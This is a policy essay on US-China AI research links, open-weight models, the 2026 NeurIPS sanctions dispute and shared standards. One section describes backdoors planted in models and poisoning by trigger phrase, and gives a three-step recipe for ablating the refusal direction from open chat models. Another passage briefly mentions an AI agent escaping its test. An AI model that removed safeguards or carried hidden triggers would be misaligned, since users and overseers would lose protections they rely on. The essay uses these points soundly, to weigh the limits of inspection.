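Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after peer review, which ties it more closely to conferences. Researchers excluded from a conference may therefore find it harder to post policy arguments on arXiv, though they can still post experimental results.

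### Joint papers and borrowed models

Counts of joint US-China research depend heavily on the measure. Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reports that joint AI papers fell from more than 10,000 in 2020 to 9,660 in 2021. ETO, using a different collection of papers, found a rise of about 3 per cent between the same two years. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cited Georgetown University data showing more than 46,000 joint papers over a decade.

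Studies that extend past 2021 mostly describe shares and patterns. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), citing Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, reported that the share of joint papers has been falling and that the partnership peaked in 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025 and described the years since 2022 as "strategic bifurcation", with one network forming around each country. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and linked a fall in international collaboration on machine learning after 2020 to less collaboration between China and the United States.

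*New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), which draws on a commercial database, reports that China nevertheless remains the strongest AI research partner for the United States, Britain and the European Union. These findings are compatible because China's output has grown so fast. The same joint papers can support three different headlines, as an invented example shows.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
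|---|---|---|
| American papers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Chinese papers | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Joint papers (included in both rows above) | 100 | 180 |
| Joint share of American papers | 10% | 15% |
| Joint share of Chinese papers | 10% | 7.5% |
| Joint papers divided by the two countries' average output | 10% | 10% |

The real data resemble the middle rows. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers nearly 500,000 papers up to 2021, found that American authors became increasingly likely to work with Chinese ones, while the rate at which Chinese authors worked with Americans fell slightly after 2017. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that joint papers and mutual citations grew between 2000 and 2021, but by less than expected given the two countries' output. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think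 tank ASPI, uses the adjusted measure in the last row. In its data, which cover critical technologies in general, collaboration began to fall in 2019, and the decline looks steeper after the adjustment.

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, found that joint work has more influence than work by either country alone. That does not prove that collaboration improves the research, because strong researchers have more foreign contacts, and a paper with authors in both countries has two home audiences that may cite it.

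Much of the exchange happens through people. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a study in which the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Ren Mengye of New York University, who helped to organise NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he sees very few collaborations between the two countries and that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Both accounts can be true if Chinese researchers stay in America but become wary of working with people in China.

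*What AI race?*, PulseAugur's machine-written summary of Viola Zhou's reporting for the news site Rest of World, describes how American laboratories inspired Chinese ones, and how DeepSeek and Qwen have since influenced researchers in the United States. Developers in both countries have also built on each other's models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of its R1 model built on Meta's Llama. A month later the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions Chinese censors would block.

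American companies have also built commercial products on Chinese open models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged that its Composer 2 model had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it had not mentioned at launch. Cursor's American customers did not know what they were using, so open models can leave an information gap inside the borrowing country.

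### The case for open weights as common ground

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper proposed in The Wire China that the two governments begin with open-weight models.

Researchers anywhere can examine a model whose parameters are public and test whether it meets a standard, so neither government has to trust the other or admit inspectors. Both governments have an interest in open models. Washington's AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation, and Beijing relies on them to spread AI through industry and to soften the effect of American chip controls. The two countries also share the risks. A model that helps criminals write malware in one country will help them in the other, and a serious accident could turn the public in both countries against open releases.

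Loke and Casper also point to work already under way. China's Cyberspace Administration urged developers of open models in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank close to the government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models and compared them with American ones. Loke and Casper suggest a small working group of technical and policy experts that would meet regularly, share concerns and perhaps write common standards for high-risk open models. They think the group's main risk is that either side might use safety standards to harm the other's companies.

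### What weights leave hidden

Open models are easier to inspect than closed ones, but inspection still takes equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, occupies 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory needs at least seven to hold the model. A university can rent those for an afternoon, but a regulator without engineers cannot do much with the model.

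An outsider can't tell from a model's weights alone how much computation went into training it. The rule of thumb used for DeepSeek's V3 was six calculations per active parameter per token of training text. The number of active parameters can be read from the published files, but the amount of text has to be guessed. If DeepSeek had not published the amount of text used for V3, a guess of 10 to 30 trillion tokens would have put the total between 2.2 × 10²⁴ and 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, not counting any failed runs.

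Training data stay mostly hidden too. Models memorise some passages word for word, and researchers can extract them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that GPT-J, an open model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training text. Extraction can prove that a particular document was in the training data, but it cannot produce a full list of the documents used.

Hidden behaviour is the most serious limit on the argument from inspection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 how a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor in a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Anyone with a secret key could then alter an input slightly to get the answer they wanted. In one version, no practical amount of querying would reveal the backdoor. In another, which worked for a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot, even someone with the parameters and the training data could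 not find it. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

A developer may also release a model with a backdoor without knowing it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned training documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. American and Chinese companies train on much of the same public web, so one saboteur could poison models in both countries.

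Inspection works when a tester thinks of the right thing to try. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's R1 on its own machines and asked it for code. About 19 per cent of the answers contained serious flaws in ordinary conditions, rising to 27 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had intended this, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. DeepSeek could have repeated the test and disputed the result, which is the kind of exchange Loke and Casper have in mind.

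Safeguards are the second weak point, because anyone who downloads a model can remove them. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a cheap way to do this that worked on 13 open chat models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

1. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
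2. Average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction r that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers.
3. Scale r to length one and remove it from every activation x, so that the model works with x − (x·r)r.

The altered model seldom refuses requests and is otherwise about as capable as before. Nobody can recall copies of a released model, so a developer who discovers a danger a month later can only warn people.

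One defence, which Casper helped to develop, survives better. O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data before training a small model of about 7 billion parameters. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of biological text, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the request. Such filtering is a good first subject for a joint working group, since neither side would have to reveal a commercial secret and each can test the other's result by trying to undo it.

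Open weights therefore give both sides a good way to study what a released model does. They are much less useful for learning about a developer's resources or its next model, and an inspection that finds no backdoor does not prove that the model has none.

### Limits, closures and a change of owner

American restrictions have mostly applied to government use of Chinese AI. Texas, New York and other states barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, and some federal agencies did the same. These rules often treat DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to China, the same as a copy of its model on an American server, which need not send data anywhere. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill that would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison terms for violators. A law like that would force Hugging Face to take down a large share of its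 most popular models. Determined users could still share the files, but the companies and universities that publish their findings would stop using them.

Chinese laboratories may decide on their own to stop releasing model weights. Their leaders told Graylin and colleagues in July that the government was not pressing them to keep weights private, and they described Alibaba's decision to close some models as a business choice. Press reports that month, however, described planned limits. Graylin offers three possible explanations: the laboratories had not heard about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the limits would be narrower than a ban on open releases. The October assessment that open releases would continue fits the third.

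Commercial pressure could matter more than policy in whether Chinese companies keep releasing their model weights. Graylin found that these companies earn little at home from text models, and that selling access abroad has become their main source of growth. When a company releases its weights, American hosting firms can sell the same service to its foreign customers, which gives the company a reason to stop.

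In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. The purchase changes little about the legal position of Chinese models on the site, because Hugging Face was already an American company subject to American export rules, but it does change the owner's incentives. Nvidia gains when people download open models, including Chinese ones, and run them on its chips. It has less reason to help models that run best on Huawei's chips. It could also see which models are gaining users before anyone else does. Chinese developers could reasonably ask for published rules on how the site ranks models and who inside Nvidia can see download records.

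### The NeurIPS dispute

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most prestigious meetings in machine learning. About 25,000 people attended in 2025, according to KrASIA. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a leading sponsor that year. China also overtook the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

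Both sides have documented the 2026 dispute, so there is no doubt that it happened.

- **23 March.** The organisers published a handbook with a link to a US Treasury search tool. The Transmitter (2026), a neuroscience magazine, explains that the tool covers more sanctions lists than the conference has to obey. Read literally, the rule excluded companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reported.
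- **25 and 26 March.** The China Computer Federation urged researchers to refuse to review or submit papers, and threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott too, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026).
- **27 March.** The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main federation of scientific societies, stopped funding attendance and said that it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects. CAST's *Statement* (2026) still allows Chinese societies to judge the papers on their merits. On the same day the conference apologised.

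NeurIPS (2026) blamed the error on a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only "specially designated nationals" (people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business at all) and anyone the conference reasonably believes to be affiliated with them. Huawei, SMIC and the facial-recognition company SenseTime are on a narrower Treasury list that stops Americans from buying their shares, so their researchers can submit. The corrected page still wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

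The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its position despite the apology, and that one former NeurIPS area chair knew many colleagues who would stay away for fear of seeming "politically incorrect". National scientific bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. However, the 2026 NeurIPS organising committee still includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. The error was honest and lasted four days, but it gave people in China who already wanted a separate system an enduring argument for one, much as the ZTE ban did for chips.

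In May 2019, after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering society IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the ban within days, once the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has responded to American control of the shared layers partly by building its own institutions. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy signed. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and in September he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

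The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* presents WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals. Graylin agrees that this is Beijing's motive, but thinks WAICO's programme of training, data and computing for poorer countries resembles what the United Nations wants to fund. He thinks outsiders should seek observer status and join WAICO's technical work on evaluation.

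Washington is discouraging countries from working with both sides. The State Department has warned that it will not trust a Pax Silica member that also does serious work for a rival AI initiative, the Associated Press reported in *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026). Kazakhstan has joined both groups, and has a data-centre investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to 10 billion dollars.

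WAICO will do little to narrow the information gap between China and the United States while Americans stay out, because neither side learns anything about the other there. It could still affect which software and models engineers in 29 countries learn to use. If an American university sent an observer, it would at least know which standards those engineers were being taught.

### Common standards for AI agents

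AI agents need an agreed way to connect to tools, databases and one another. The Chinese and American industries have already converged in this area without their governments. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools, in November 2024. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had adopted it by spring 2025, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation that December.

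The next standards matter more for safety. If every agent's network traffic carried a credential naming its operator, a hospital that found an agent intruding on its network could identify the company responsible in minutes. OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents after the Hugging Face attack. The credential would have to come from the operator's network equipment, because an agent that had escaped its test might not present one, and a criminal would not. Either government might want to use these credentials to monitor foreign companies. A standard could reduce that risk by revealing the operator's identity only to the network the agent entered.

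Graylin recounts a session in Shanghai where speakers argued that the two countries do not need common laws for this, as long as their separate systems can exchange a few agreed messages. Technical committees are well suited to settling the format of those messages. ISO's AI committee has an American secretariat and held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018.

### Shared computing and the clean energy precedent

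Some researchers would like a data centre in a third country that both sides could use for safety work. Rivals have shared a scientific machine before. SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan that produces intense X-rays, opened in 2017 with Iran, Israel and the Palestinian Authority among its members.

American chip rules would limit the size of the centre. The November 2026 threshold of 12 million points equals about 330 advanced chips. If each chip does 2.25 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second and training uses a third of that, the centre could do about 2.1 × 10²² calculations a day. At that rate, it would need five months to repeat DeepSeek's main V3 training run. That is ample capacity for testing models but far too little to compete with a frontier laboratory. A centre in Singapore would probably still need an American licence, or an owner headquartered in the United States that filed monthly reports.

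Both sides can already test an open-weight model on their own machines, so a shared centre would add something only if Chinese and American researchers worked there side by side. They would then pick up the practical knowledge that papers leave out, but security officials in both capitals would fear that exchange.

The US and Chinese governments have paid for joint research before, through the US-China Clean Energy Research Center. Presidents Obama and Hu announced it in November 2009, with 150 million dollars over five years for work on cleaner coal, efficient buildings and electric vehicles. Each country covered half, from public and private money, and American government funds went only to American institutions. The American half came to 15 million dollars a year, the same as CAISI's entire budget today.

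The US-China Clean Energy Research Center took longer to settle its rules on intellectual property than its research topics. Each of its three research groups had a technology management plan that both governments endorsed. Partners kept the rights to anything they had invented before joining, and agreed in advance how to divide the rights to anything they invented together. No well-known dispute tested the plans. A second phase added subjects such as heavy trucks and water, but the two governments let the centre lapse around 2020, when relations were poor.

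An AI version of the old centre could copy its separate budgets, so that each legislature could see that its money stayed in its own country. The ownership rules could be simpler, because partners could publish everything under an open licence and exclude any topic they would not publish. But the old centre's work on cleaner coal posed little military risk, so it offers no guidance on how to keep a joint project from helping the other side's army.

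### Keeping a shared resource usable

Maintainers of code or models should write down who can lose access and why before anyone demands a removal. In October 2024 Linux developers removed about a dozen Russian maintainers from the project's official list, citing only "compliance requirements", and spent the following days defending the decision. Maintainers should also keep full copies in at least two countries, with hashes so users can check that the copies match. Two people from different employers should approve each important change. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils, planted by a contributor who had spent two years earning the trust of an overworked maintainer. Nobody has publicly established who the contributor was, so a rule against one nationality would not have helped.

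Conference organisers should link to the exact sanctions list that binds them, and ask a researcher from each affected country to read the rule before they publish it. They should also explain how they will judge whether someone is "affiliated" with a barred body, and let authors appeal. NeurIPS is meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris in December 2026, so a Chinese student without an American visa can still present. But Chinese authors may gather in Sydney and American ones in Atlanta. The organisers could reduce this risk by putting authors of related papers at the same site.

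Funders should pay for routine needs such as hosting, translated documentation and security reviews, which companies tend to neglect. They should also not follow CAST in making grants depend on one country's conferences.

| Sign of a split | How to check it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models appear on ModelScope but not Hugging Face, or much later | Compare release dates on the two sites | A licence review |
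| A Chinese version of a shared framework stops exchanging changes with the original | Count the months since the last exchange | The code only suits one kind of chip |
| New models from the two countries have fewer tests in common | List the benchmarks in each launch report | Old tests have become too easy |
| A project drops contributors by country without a published rule | Follow its list of maintainers | People have changed jobs |
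| Chinese papers at international conferences fall while those at Chinese conferences rise | Use authors' affiliations | Travel costs and visas |

The accepted papers at NeurIPS in December will give early evidence on the last sign. Analysts should compare the Chinese share with that of 2025 and with the share at other leading conferences in 2026, which the boycott did not target. A fall only at NeurIPS would probably be due to the dispute, while a fall at all of them would suggest that Chinese researchers are leaving the shared conferences for reasons an apology cannot fix.
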